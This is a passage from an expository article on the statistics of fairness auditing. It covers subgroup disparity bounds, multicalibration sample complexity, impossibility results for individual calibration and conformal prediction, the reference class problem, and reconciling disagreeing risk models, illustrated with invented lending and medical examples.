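For example, take all groups of the form "everyone over a certain age". An age limit can include or exclude any one person. But with two people aged 30 and 50, no limit includes the younger and excludes the older, so the VC dimension is 1, even though there are infinitely many possible limits. A finite collection also has a limited VC dimension, because including and excluding k people in every combination takes at least 2^k groups. The 2,592 European groups therefore have a VC dimension of at most 11. A collection that contains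 every possible set of people, including the set of people the classifier got wrong, has an unlimited VC dimension.

If m is the number of people in the sample, the error in the weighted disparity is at most roughly

√(((V₁ + V₂) × log m + log(1/δ)) / m)

for all the groups at once, except with probability δ. V₂ is the VC dimension of the collection of groups. V₁ is that of the family of classifiers, which matters when the auditor uses the same data to train the classifier. The property is called uniform convergence, because the estimates for all groups approach the truth together.

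The collection of all one-person groups has VC dimension 1, because a one-person group can contain either of two people or neither, but never both. The collection therefore satisfies the VC condition, and the theorem applies to it. But the theorem's guarantee adds little for one-person groups, because their weighted disparities are almost zero in a large population anyway.

Other measures also avoid exponential growth in the sample size. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a way to compare distributions using a sample that grows only linearly with the number of protected attributes, although the number of subgroups grows exponentially.

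An auditor who recruits members of a rare group directly may need only 196 of them instead of a random sample of 196,000 people. But direct recruitment also raises the group's share of the data, and therefore its weighted disparity. Suppose, as Himmelreich and colleagues do, that a classifier is 15% accurate for a minority and 85% accurate overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.007. If extra recruitment raises that share to 20%, the weighted disparity becomes 0.14, although the classifier treats the minority no worse than before. A company could therefore pass a fairness check more easily by collecting less data about minorities. To prevent this, the auditor can weight each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the sample.

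### Finding the worst group

Even with enough data, an auditor has to find the group with the largest violation. A computer can check 2,592 groups one by one, but 40 yes-or-no attributes define about 12 billion billion groups if a group can leave some attributes unspecified, as in "black women of any age".

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is essentially equivalent to agnostic learning, the machine learning problem of finding a good rule in a given family even when no rule fits the data perfectly. Here the rule has to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. If being a black woman over 40 helps predict a rejection, the lender rejects black women over 40 unusually often. Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules, so no fast method is likely to find the worst group every time.

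Hsu and colleagues later looked for easier cases. They studied groups defined by a points system, in which each attribute adds or subtracts points and everyone above a cut-off belongs to the group. They assumed that the attributes are independent and that each follows a bell curve. They found an algorithm that gets within any fixed tolerance of the worst violation in a reasonable time if the cut-off is the average score, so that each group contains half the population. They also showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee anything useful if the cut-off can be anywhere, given standard assumptions from cryptography.

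Huang and Juba (2026) then proved in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that the easier case is also hard if the tolerance must tighten, even very slowly, as the number of attributes grows. Their proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard to solve.

This is why Kearns and colleagues used a shortcut, linear regression, to search for the worst subgroup in their experiments. A violation found this way is easy to confirm on new data, but the search can miss violations.

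### The cost of multicalibration

Building a system that is fair to many groups can take much more data than auditing an existing one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) establishes how much data is necessary for multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in every group of a large collection.

For each score, the paper takes the difference between the score and the average outcome of the group members who get it, then multiplies this difference by those members' share of the whole population. The sum over all scores is the group's error, and no group's error may exceed ε.

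Plain calibration, which treats everyone as one group, needs about ε^-2 people for an error of ε, because it only requires estimating an average. The lender, for example, could give all 200 applicants a score of 0.41, the share who would repay. Multicalibration needs about ε^-3 people in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 8,000 people instead of 400 for an error of 0.05, and a million instead of 10,000 for an error of 0.01.

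The proof constructs a case in which no shortcut like the single score of 0.41 works:

1. There are m kinds of people, where m is roughly 1/ε. The chance of a positive outcome rises from each kind to the next, like a staircase.
2. The exact height of each step hides a secret, because it is shifted slightly in one of two directions. The shifts are about 1/m in size.
3. Because the staircase always rises, any given score is too high for everyone below some step and too low for everyone above it. A small, carefully chosen collection of groups can detect errors with this pattern wherever the dividing step is. A predictor that is calibrated on all these groups must therefore be nearly right about every kind of person.
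4. Anyone with such a predictor could read off the secret shifts. But detecting a shift of 1/m takes about m² people of that kind, by the square-root rule for sampling error. With m kinds, the total is about m³, or ε^-3.

The paper also shows that this many people is enough. The method goes through the sample one person at a time, updating its predictions, and then averages all the prediction rules it used. The number of people needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. By the same measure, the guarantee for the original multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires about ε^-7 people, which is more than a billion for an error of 0.05. If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, the number of people needed grows only as ε^-2, because the predictor can estimate a separate average for each combination of groups.

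As with the weighted disparity, very small groups pass automatically. With ε = 0.05, this includes any group smaller than 5% of the population. If a group makes up 1/1000 of the population and its scores are off by 0.05, its weighted error is only 0.00005. To guarantee an error that small, ε must be 0.00005. In the worst case, the check then needs data on 20,000³, or about 8 trillion, people, roughly a thousand times the world's population.

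The figure of 8 trillion, however, comes from applying the same weighted limit to every group, including the large ones. In a group that makes up half the population, a weighted error of 0.00005 means that scores are off by only 0.0001 on average, which is 500 times stricter than 0.05. An auditor who wants an error of about 0.05 within each group, and ignores groups smaller than 1/1000 of the population, needs less data. The guarantee for the original algorithm then requires about 450 billion people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is still far too many, but protecting small groups does not require 8 trillion.

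Checking an existing predictor takes much less data than building one. In *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020) showed that measuring calibration to within ε takes about 1/(ε²γψ) people. Here γ is the share of the population in the smallest group the auditor checks, and ψ is the smallest fraction of a group that must receive a score for the auditor to check that score. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 1/1000, the auditor needs about 400,000 people if everyone in the group gets the same score. Checking scores that only a tenth of the group receives takes about 4 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but Shabat and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. The result concerns how accurately an auditor can measure calibration, and does not guarantee that any of the predictors under consideration is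 well calibrated.

A predictor needs even more data if it has to predict more than an average. A hospital planning its beds may want to predict both how long patients will stay and how much their stays will vary. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) explains why it cannot predict the variation alone. Suppose one kind of patient always stays one day and another, equally common, always stays two. The variance within each kind is zero, so a predictor that is calibrated on each kind must predict zero for everyone. But the variance among all patients together is 1/4, so zero is wrong for the group as a whole. The conflict disappears if the hospital also predicts the average stay, because the two kinds of patient then get different predictions.

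Lu and colleagues proved that predicting k linked quantities in this way takes about ε^-(k+2) people. The staircase becomes a k-dimensional grid with about (1/ε)^k kinds of people, and each kind still needs about ε^-2 people. For an error of 0.05, predicting an average and a measure of spread takes about 160,000 people. Adding skewness, which shows whether a few patients stay much longer than the rest, raises that to 3.2 million.

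## Can a guarantee to each individual be verified from finite data?

With enough data, an auditor can check a group that includes one person in 1,000. But if a system records exact incomes, dates or images, every person may have a profile that nobody else shares. In that case no sample, however large, can verify that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated for each individual. Statisticians have proved a similar limit for prediction intervals. Both limits depend on exact conditions, and an auditor can avoid them by making stronger assumptions or offering a weaker guarantee.

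### Why no test can verify individual calibration

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, study forecasts of a number, such as a person's income next year. For each profile x, the forecaster h gives a range of possible incomes and their probabilities. Let u be the position of the actual outcome within that forecast, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so that an income equal to the predicted median has u = 0.5. The forecast is calibrated for profile x if u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The income then has a 50% chance of being below the predicted median, a 10% chance of being below the predicted tenth percentile, and so on. The error for x is the area between the actual and the ideal curve:

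err(x) = ∫₀¹ |P(u ≤ r) − r| dr

It is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecast and can never exceed 1/2.

An auditor now applies some test T to the forecaster and a sample of people. The test can be any rule at all that returns yes or no. Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 1 has three conditions:

- no single profile has a positive probability, so no two people in the sample share one
- the forecaster is deterministic, so it always gives the same forecast for the same profile
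- the test returns yes with some probability κ > 0 when the data come from a distribution F

There is then another distribution F′, with the same mix of profiles, such that

- P(T = yes) ≥ κ when the data come from F′
- err(x) ≥ 1/4 for every profile x under F′

Even if the forecaster is perfect under F, any test that sometimes passes it would pass it at least as often in a world where it is badly miscalibrated for everyone.

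The proof builds F′ by fixing everyone's outcome in advance. For each profile, it draws one outcome at random from the distribution F gives that profile, and assigns that outcome to everyone with the profile. Each possible set of draws defines a fixed world. If an auditor doesn't know which world the data come from and sees each profile at most once, the data have the same distribution as under F. The test's pass rate averaged over the fixed worlds is therefore κ, so at least one world has a pass rate of κ or more. In that world, u is a single number for each profile. The area between the cumulative distribution of a single number and that of a uniform distribution is at least 1/4, with the minimum at u = 0.5.

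The same argument works for yes-or-no labels. Suppose there are four profiles, a lender gives all of them a 50% chance of repaying, and this is correct. An auditor samples two people with different profiles and passes the lender if exactly one of them repays, which happens half the time. Now toss a coin once for each profile and fix the result for good. The coins can land in 16 ways:

| Profiles that always repay | Number of worlds | Chance that the lender passes |
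|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 1 or 3 of 4 | 8 | 1/2 |
| None or all | 2 | 0 |

The average over the 16 worlds is 1/2, as the proof requires. In six of those worlds, the lender passes more often than it would with correct scores, even though its score for every applicant is wrong by 50 points.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the argument works just as well if outcomes are slightly random, so it doesn't depend on a fixed world, which may seem implausible. They also conclude that no learning algorithm can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster, because running such an algorithm would amount to verifying individual calibration, which is impossible from finite data.

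Refuting individual calibration is still possible. If 70% of people have incomes below their predicted medians, the forecaster cannot be calibrated for each of them. (Metric fairness can be even easier to refute, since one pair of similar people with very different chances is enough.)

### Large groups that nobody named in advance

Zhao and colleagues prove a matching result for a weaker guarantee, that the forecaster is calibrated on every group above a given size. In a fixed world, either the people with outcomes at or above their predicted median or the people with outcomes below it make up at least half the population. Because that group's outcomes all fall on the same side of the median, its calibration error is at least 1/8. No test can therefore verify that calibration error is below 1/8 on every group above a minimum size, if that minimum is less than half the population.

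They summarise which guarantees a forecaster can achieve:

| | Each individual | Every group above a minimum size | Groups named in advance | The population on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic forecaster | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Randomized forecaster | Yes, with caveats | Yes, with caveats | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no method can guarantee the property, although a deterministic forecaster might still be right by luck. The guarantee for randomized forecasters is weaker because it holds with a probability that depends partly on the forecaster's own random draws.

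### Prediction intervals for each person

Instead of a full forecast, a doctor might give a patient a range that should contain the true result with 95% probability, such as a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 points. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, produces such ranges with almost no assumptions. In one version, the doctor trains a model on some past patients and measures its errors on 99 others. The range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest of those errors. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so their true result falls within the range at least 95% of the time.

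That figure is an average over patients. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, the ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for everyone else. A patient would want the 95% to apply to people with their own profile:

P(Y is in C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

Here C(x) is the range for profile x, Y is the outcome, and α is the permitted miss rate, such as 5%. Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved that a method can guarantee this for every distribution only if its ranges have infinite average length wherever profiles do not repeat.

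Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the cleanest statement. If a method has this guarantee, and no profile has a positive probability, then for every profile x and every outcome y,

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The range must include every conceivable outcome, however absurd, at least 95% of the time. The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick a profile x and an absurd outcome y, such as a fall of 200 points.
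2. Imagine a world in which one patient in a billion has exactly this profile and this outcome, and everyone else is as before. Nobody else has profile x, so a fall of 200 points is certain for that profile. The guarantee covers this world too, so the range for x must include 200 at least 95% of the time.
3. In a sample of 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing any of these odd patients is at most one in 100,000. The method almost always gets the same data as in the ordinary world, so there too the range must include 200 at least 94.999% of the time.
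4. The odd patients can be as rare as one likes, which brings the figure up to 95%.

A method could meet the guarantee without looking at any data, by returning the full range of possible values 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise. The theorem shows that no method can be more informative than this on any distribution without repeated profiles. This includes well-behaved distributions, where narrow ranges might seem possible, because a finite sample cannot rule out an unusual patient.

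The guarantee is just as empty for yes-or-no labels, even though they have no infinite ranges. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) treats leaving a label out of the answer as rejecting a hypothesis. It then applies a 1950s result by Le Cam that limits how often a test can reject one hypothesis in favour of another when the data cannot distinguish them. With two labels and 95% coverage, the answer must contain at least 1.9 labels on average, so a lender would have to answer "may repay or may default" at least 90% of the time.

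The lender might instead ask for a range around each applicant's chance of repaying that is right for 95% of applicants, not for every profile. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) reviews earlier proofs that this fails too. If profiles never repeat, such a range must also contain the applicant's actual outcome, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. Suppose everyone has an 80% chance of repaying. A range that leaves out 0 misses the outcome of the 20% who default, so at most a quarter of the ranges can leave it out. Even fewer can leave out 1, because those ranges miss the 80% who repay. At least three quarters of the ranges must therefore run from 0% to 100%, however large the sample.

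### The price of covering every large group

Barber and colleagues asked what happens if the 95% coverage has to hold only for groups that make up at least a share δ of the population, but for all such groups at once. A crude way to achieve this is to raise coverage for the whole population. If a method misses only 0.5% of all patients, any tenth of the population has a miss rate of at most 5%, even if every miss falls in that tenth. In general, covering every group of share at least δ at level 1 − α this way takes overall coverage of 1 − αδ.

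They proved that when profiles do not repeat, no method can do essentially better. Let L(q) be the shortest average length that a range could have with overall coverage q if the distribution were known. Any method with the guarantee has an average length of at least

the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α) / (1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ)

With c = 1 this is L(1 − αδ), the length for the crude solution. Smaller values of c allow for methods that sometimes return an empty range and compensate by returning longer ranges at other times.

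The size of this penalty depends on how common large errors are. The table compares two cases in which errors follow the same pattern for everyone. In one, the pattern is a bell curve, and in the other, the chance of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t². The last column gives the fewest held-out patients the crude solution needs to produce a finite range.

| Smallest group covered | Overall coverage needed | Length, bell curve | Length, large errors common | Held-out patients |
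|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 199 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 1,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 2.1 times | 32 times | 19,999 |

A hospital might accept ranges that are twice as long if the errors follow a bell curve, but with the other pattern the ranges soon become useless. In both cases, the ranges grow without limit as the smallest group shrinks towards one person.

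The reason is that people can identify some groups only after seeing the results. One such group is the tenth of patients whose results are the most surprising for their profiles. If profiles never repeat, the data can't show whether these patients were unlucky or whether their profiles always lead to such results. In the second case, their profiles define a group, so the guarantee covers them. Barber and colleagues proved that the method must therefore cover 95% of these patients. The classifier's mistakes cause the same problem when fairness has to hold for every subgroup.

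A wide range can satisfy this guarantee because it sets only a minimum for coverage. Calibration is stricter because it requires u to be evenly spread, so a deterministic forecaster cannot satisfy it by making vague forecasts.

### Profiles that repeat

All these proofs fail if the auditor sees the same profile several times. In a fixed world, two people with the same profile always have the same outcome, so if one repays and the other defaults, the auditor can rule that world out.

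Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a guarantee for each profile is easy when there are few possible profiles. Their method ranks the errors separately for each profile. At 95% coverage, the prediction range is infinite for any profile with fewer than 19 held-out people.

Lee and Barber worked out what happens between this case and the one where no profile ever repeats. They count the profiles needed to cover most of the population and call this number, M, the effective support size. It can be far smaller than the number of possible profiles if most combinations of features are rare. For a sample of n people, they found two regimes:

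- If M is much larger than n², a sample probably contains no repeats, and ranges for people's chances cannot shrink towards zero.
- If M is much smaller than n², the ranges can shrink, and their length is proportional to M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

The limit of n² comes from the number of pairs. A sample of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, so even with 10 million equally common profiles, a few pairs will match. This happens even though the sample misses nearly all of the profiles. Matching pairs can reveal that people's profiles determine their outcomes. Suppose a lender gives everyone a score of 0.8, and two people have the same profile. Each has an error of 0.2 if they repay and −0.8 if they default. If the score is right and their outcomes are independent, the product of the two errors averages zero. If the profile determines the outcome, both errors are the same, and with 80% of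 people repaying, the product averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Lee and Barber's method combines such comparisons to estimate how far the scores are from the true probabilities overall, and puts a range of that size around every score.

This exception has limits. The ranges are right for 95% of people, but the method does not identify the other 5%. The rate also leaves out large constants. At 95% confidence, a sample of 10,000 is too small for the formula to give any range narrower than 0% to 100%, however few profiles there are. Knowing how common each profile is or that the outcome is yes or no does not help, because Lee and Barber proved that the same lower limit applies.

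Repeats also quickly become rare as features are added, since 27 yes-or-no features give more possible profiles than the square of 10,000. An auditor can make repeats more common by dropping features or rounding incomes to the nearest $10,000, but the guarantee then applies to everyone with the same simplified profile. Two applicants who differ only in the details that were removed get the same guarantee, even if one is far more likely to repay.

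### Assuming that similar people have similar chances

If chances change only gradually from one profile to the next, an auditor can learn about one person from people who are nearly the same. Statisticians call this gradual change smoothness. In its simplest form, a Lipschitz condition, the difference between two people's chances is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their profiles. This rules out a lone patient whose chances differ sharply from those of people with almost the same profile.

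The assumption becomes less useful as the number of features grows. Suppose that each feature runs from 0 to 1 and that chances change by about 0.1 over a tenth of that range. An auditor who divides each feature into ten bands gets 10 cells for one feature, 100 for two and 10^d for d. To estimate the chance in each cell to within about 0.1 takes about 100 people, so the total is about 10^(d+2). This agrees with the general rate that Lee and Barber report, in which the length of a range shrinks as n^(−β/(2β + d)). The number β measures how smooth the chances are, and a Lipschitz condition corresponds to β = 1. Leaving out constants, this gives:

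| Number of features | Length with a million people | People needed for a length of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 10 million |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |

Ten features are not many for a credit file, and a trillion people is more than a hundred times the world's population.

Smoothness is also hard to check, which Zhao and colleagues give as a reason not to rely on it. Their proof shows why. The fixed worlds are as jagged as possible, since neighbouring profiles get unrelated outcomes, yet together they produce the same data as a smooth world where outcomes depend partly on chance. Any test that sometimes certifies the smooth world would therefore certify some jagged world at least as often. Data can refute a particular degree of smoothness, for example if 90% of people with incomes just above $30,000 repay and only 40% of those just below do,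 but they cannot rule out such a jump elsewhere. Lee and Barber add that estimating β from the data does not solve this, because the rate above can be achieved only if β is already known. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as whether any law or benefit has a cut-off at a certain income.

A full statistical model gives a stronger guarantee but requires stronger assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression. If outcomes are a linear function of the features plus bell-curve noise of the same size for everyone, the textbook 95% range is exactly right at every profile, even in a small sample. But this guarantee to each individual depends on everyone being equally predictable. If the noise is three times as large for half the population as for the other half, then with plenty of data the textbook range covers about 86% of the noisier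 half and almost all of the other.

### Naming the groups in advance

The last option keeps the minimum group size but limits which groups the guarantee covers. A hospital could divide patients into fixed categories, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and rank the errors separately in each. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the 95% guarantee then holds in every category, with no smoothness assumption.

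Barber and colleagues extended this to groups that overlap. Their method calculates a range for each sufficiently large group that a patient belongs to and gives the patient the longest one. The collection could contain, for example, every ball of similar patients, meaning everyone within some distance of a central profile. Whether the ranges are short enough to be useful depends on the collection's VC dimension, the measure of complexity that also limits subgroup audits:

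- If the VC dimension is much smaller than δn / (log n)², the ranges are nearly as short as the best ones of this type.
- If almost every set of 2n + 2 profiles can be split in every possible way by groups in the collection, the ranges can be no shorter than in the crude solution. (For this result, the guarantee must also hold for some data in which people's records are not independent.)

For balls in d features, the VC dimension is d + 1. With 10,000 held-out patients and groups of at least a tenth of the population, δn / (log n)² is about 12, so the theorem can support only a few features. With groups of at least a hundredth of the population, the value is about 1. Finding the longest range may also take too much computation when the collection is large.

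The requirement that a group make up at least a share δ of the population excludes one-person groups, because a profile that never repeats has a share of zero. Their complexity is not the obstacle, since the class of one-person groups has a VC dimension of only 1.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, relax the promise in another way. They draw neighbourhoods of similar people at random and allow the method to do badly in a few of them. If a is the miss rate in a neighbourhood, they require

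(average of a^k over neighbourhoods)^(1/k) ≤ α

With k = 1, this limits only the average miss rate. As k grows, it comes closer to limiting the miss rate in every neighbourhood. If α = 0.1 and k = 2, the average of a² cannot exceed 0.01. Since 0.2² is 0.04, at most a quarter of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20% or more. With k = 3, at most an eighth can.

For k = 2, Lee and Ren's method assigns a random pair of people to each neighbourhood and uses only the pairs in which both people fall inside it. The method has to control the square of the miss rate, which is the chance of missing both people. This works without any assumptions about the distribution, but small neighbourhoods need a lot of data. With α = 0.1, the formula gives an infinite range unless at least about 100 pairs fall entirely inside their neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood holds a tenth of the population, only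 one pair in 100 does, so the method needs about 20,000 people; if each holds a hundredth, it needs about 2 million. If a neighbourhood shrinks to a single profile that never repeats, no pair will fall inside it.

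## Does each person have a true probability for the score to match?

Calibration to probabilities requires each person's score to equal that person's chance of the outcome. No test can verify this if profiles never repeat. The requirement also assumes that each person has such a chance, which is hard to establish because data give rates for groups, and everyone belongs to many groups.

### One borrower with three rates

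Suppose Alice applies for a loan. She is a nurse, she rents a flat in a certain district, and she missed a payment last year. The lender's records (again invented) show how often similar borrowers defaulted:

| Group that includes Alice | Past borrowers | Defaulted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Tenants in her district | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| People who missed a payment last year | 300 | 180 | 60% |

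All three rates are correct, and the records give no reason to treat any one of them as Alice's. The lender would prefer the rate for people who fit all three descriptions, but it has never lent to such a person. Only four of the nurses had missed a payment, and two of those four defaulted, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The three rates in the table do not limit the rate for people who fit all three descriptions, since nurses in her district who miss a payment might almost always default or almost never.

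Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose rate is used as the individual's chance. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) shows how the choice of class can matter in court, using the case of Charles Shonubi. Officers caught him at a New York airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. To sentence him, the court had to estimate how much he had smuggled over possibly eight trips. A government statistician used data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi also lived in New Jersey and worked as a toll booth operator, and a reference class based on either fact would have given a different total.

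More data would not always settle how likely a person is to have a given outcome. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams and 40% of students fail statistics. Even if unlimited records made both rates exact, Karl's probability of failing would still differ depending on which rate was used.

Dawid sees little evidence that the rate settles down as the group gets narrower, and such evidence is hard to collect because the matching group shrinks to one person. Even if the rate did settle, its value might be unhelpful. With enough detail about the thumb, the air and the table, a coin toss might become perfectly predictable, and the probability of heads would then be 0 or 1.

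### From groups to people and from people to groups

The lender has so far reasoned from group to individual, by choosing a reference class and giving Alice its rate. Dawid contrasts this with reasoning from individual to group, which starts with a model that gives everyone a number. The lender can average those numbers over any large group and compare the average with the group's actual default rate. If a model gives the 500 nurses an average risk of 25% and only 10% default, the model is wrong about nurses, although nobody can tell which nurse's score is wrong. The lender can test the model on nurses, tenants and people with missed payments all at once, as multicalibration does, without deciding which group is the right one for Alice. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) builds on this approach.

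But different models can pass these tests and still disagree about Alice. One could give her 10% and another 60%, as long as other people's scores balance the difference in each group. Dawid proved that two forecasters must eventually agree if they use the same information and are calibrated on every group that information can define. This holds only over an infinite sequence of people, and changing the forecasts for any finite number of them, including Alice, would not break the calibration.

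Models that are about equally accurate can disagree about individuals, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large the disagreements can be. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their statistical method, in how they defined measurements such as tumour size, and in which of three hospitals supplied the training data. On average, the models gave a malignant tumour a higher risk than a benign one more than 90% of the time.

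With 10,000 training patients per model (synthetic records based on real ones), the middle 95% of the models' risk estimates for the same patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. On average, 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for surgery. When only the training sample varied, the average span was 4 points, so most of the disagreement came from choices that a larger sample does not settle.

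Doctors face the same problem with established tools. Chang and colleagues describe a comparison of three heart-risk scores. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on the score.

### How to reconcile two models

Roth and colleagues showed that when two models disagree substantially about many people, the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of the models. If one model gives 200 people a 60% risk of default and another gives them 10%, they cannot both be right about how many will default.

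Their procedure, called Reconcile, measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). True probabilities, if they exist, would have the lowest possible Brier score. The owners of the two models first agree on a difference ε that counts as substantial and a share α of the population that is too large to leave in dispute. They also need outcomes for people whose records neither model used in training. Then they repeat these steps:

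1. Find everyone on whom the models differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of the population.
2. Divide these people into those to whom model A gives the higher score and those to whom model B does.
3. In each set, compare each model's average score with the share of people who defaulted. The models' averages differ by more than ε, so at least one must be wrong by ε/2 or more.
4. Find the model and set with the largest value of μΔ², where μ is the set's share of the population and Δ is the gap between the outcomes and the model's average. Add Δ to all of that model's scores in that set. This reduces the model's Brier score by exactly μΔ².

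Suppose two lenders try this on 1,000 borrowers with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. Model A relies heavily on missed payments and gives Alice 60%. Model B relies on occupation and gives her 10%. The models differ substantially on 300 people. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model gives everyone in a set the same score.

| | A's score is higher (includes Alice) | B's score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 100 |
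| Score from A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Score from B | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share who defaulted | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gain from correcting A | 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0245 | 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.004 |
| Gain from correcting B | 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045 | 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.001 |

The largest gain comes from correcting A on the group of 200 people that includes Alice, so the lenders lower A's scores there from 0.60 to 0.25. The models now differ by 0.15 on these people, which no longer counts as substantial. The other 100 people are still 10% of the population, so a second round raises A's scores for them from 0.20 to 0.40, and the procedure stops.

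It always stops, because each round makes one of the models more accurate. At least one of the two sets contains α/2 of the population or more, and some model is wrong there by at least ε/2, so a correction gains at least αε²/8. The published version rounds its corrections, which can halve the gain. Since a Brier score cannot fall below zero, the number of rounds is at most

(B₁ + B₂) × 16 / (αε²)

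where B₁ and B₂ are the initial Brier scores. If both are 0.2, the lenders need at most 3,200 rounds.

In practice, far fewer rounds are enough. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times with the same ε and α, on five datasets that included credit, income and crime records. It stopped after one to seven rounds, while the formula's upper limit ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly every case, no substantial disagreement remained.

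Roth and colleagues need data on about 1/(α³ε²) people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for the result to hold in the whole population. That is 200,000 people for the two lenders, compared with about 500 to estimate the default rate in a single group that makes up 5% of the population. Including the constants from the proof raises the 200,000 to more than 50 million. But the number of people needed does not grow with the number of features or the complexity of the models. Roth and colleagues use this to answer the objection that a model's input is only a profile and never the real person. They point out that the guarantee would be the same if each record included the position of every molecule in the person's body.

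### Two models can agree and both be wrong

Reconciliation can make an individual's score worse. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in Alice's set, including Alice, had missed a payment and really had a 60% chance of defaulting, while the other 160 had a 16% chance. Model A's original score for Alice was exactly right. After the correction, A gives her 25% and B gives her 10%. The models agree by the lenders' standard, and A is more accurate overall, but both scores are far below Alice's 60% chance of defaulting.

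A further test on people with missed payments could expose that error. Other errors cannot be detected from the data, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge, because outcomes fixed in advance can look just like chance. If each day's rain were fixed in this way, its true probability would be either 0% or 100%, and two forecasters who always say 50% could agree perfectly and be wrong by 50 points every day.

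The guarantee of agreement also weakens as groups shrink. After reconciliation, the two models' average scores for a group with share μ of the population can differ by at most α/μ + ε. For the two lenders, this limit is 0.3 for half the population and 0.7 for a tenth. For groups of about 6% or less, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the difference at all. Roth and colleagues consider what to tell Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ. Because so few people are in his position, they suggest that a panel of experts could review his case or he could receive the more favourable score.

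Even the agreed score can depend on arbitrary choices. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a series of models two at a time, the order affected the result. On the income data, one order gave a final Brier score of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. The parties must also agree on which population to use, which is itself a choice of reference class. A hospital could reconcile any two of the ovarian cancer models on its own patients, but a hospital with different patients might get different scores.

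### Is there a problem to solve?

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which combines a choice of what to record about a situation with a rule for turning that record into a number. Even the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number on a die depends on ignoring how the die leaves the hand. If Alice has no probability apart from such methods, it is not puzzling that different methods give her 10%, 30% and 60%.

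Höltgen judges a method by whether it correctly predicts how many events will happen in the sets that someone cares about. A lender that assigns each of 100 borrowers a 20% risk of default can plan for 20 defaults without knowing who will default. If it predicts the number of defaults correctly for every set of loans with the same stakes, the policy with the highest expected profit will also earn the most. Probabilities are therefore useful even if everything is determined in advance.

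The argument works best for someone who makes many similar decisions and cares equally about each. The lender may not mind which 20 borrowers default, but Alice cares whether she gets a loan. Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibration over a few grave decisions, such as choosing a breast cancer treatment. In those cases, a method's good record gives some reason to trust a single prediction, but perhaps only a weak one. The argument also doesn't settle which score Alice should get, because a method could be right on average about nurses, tenants and people with missed payments and still give her almost any number.

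The dispute is more about whether it matters if true individual probabilities do not exist than about whether they exist. Dawid also denies that there are objective individual risks, and Roth and colleagues take no position.

### What a fair score could mean for Alice

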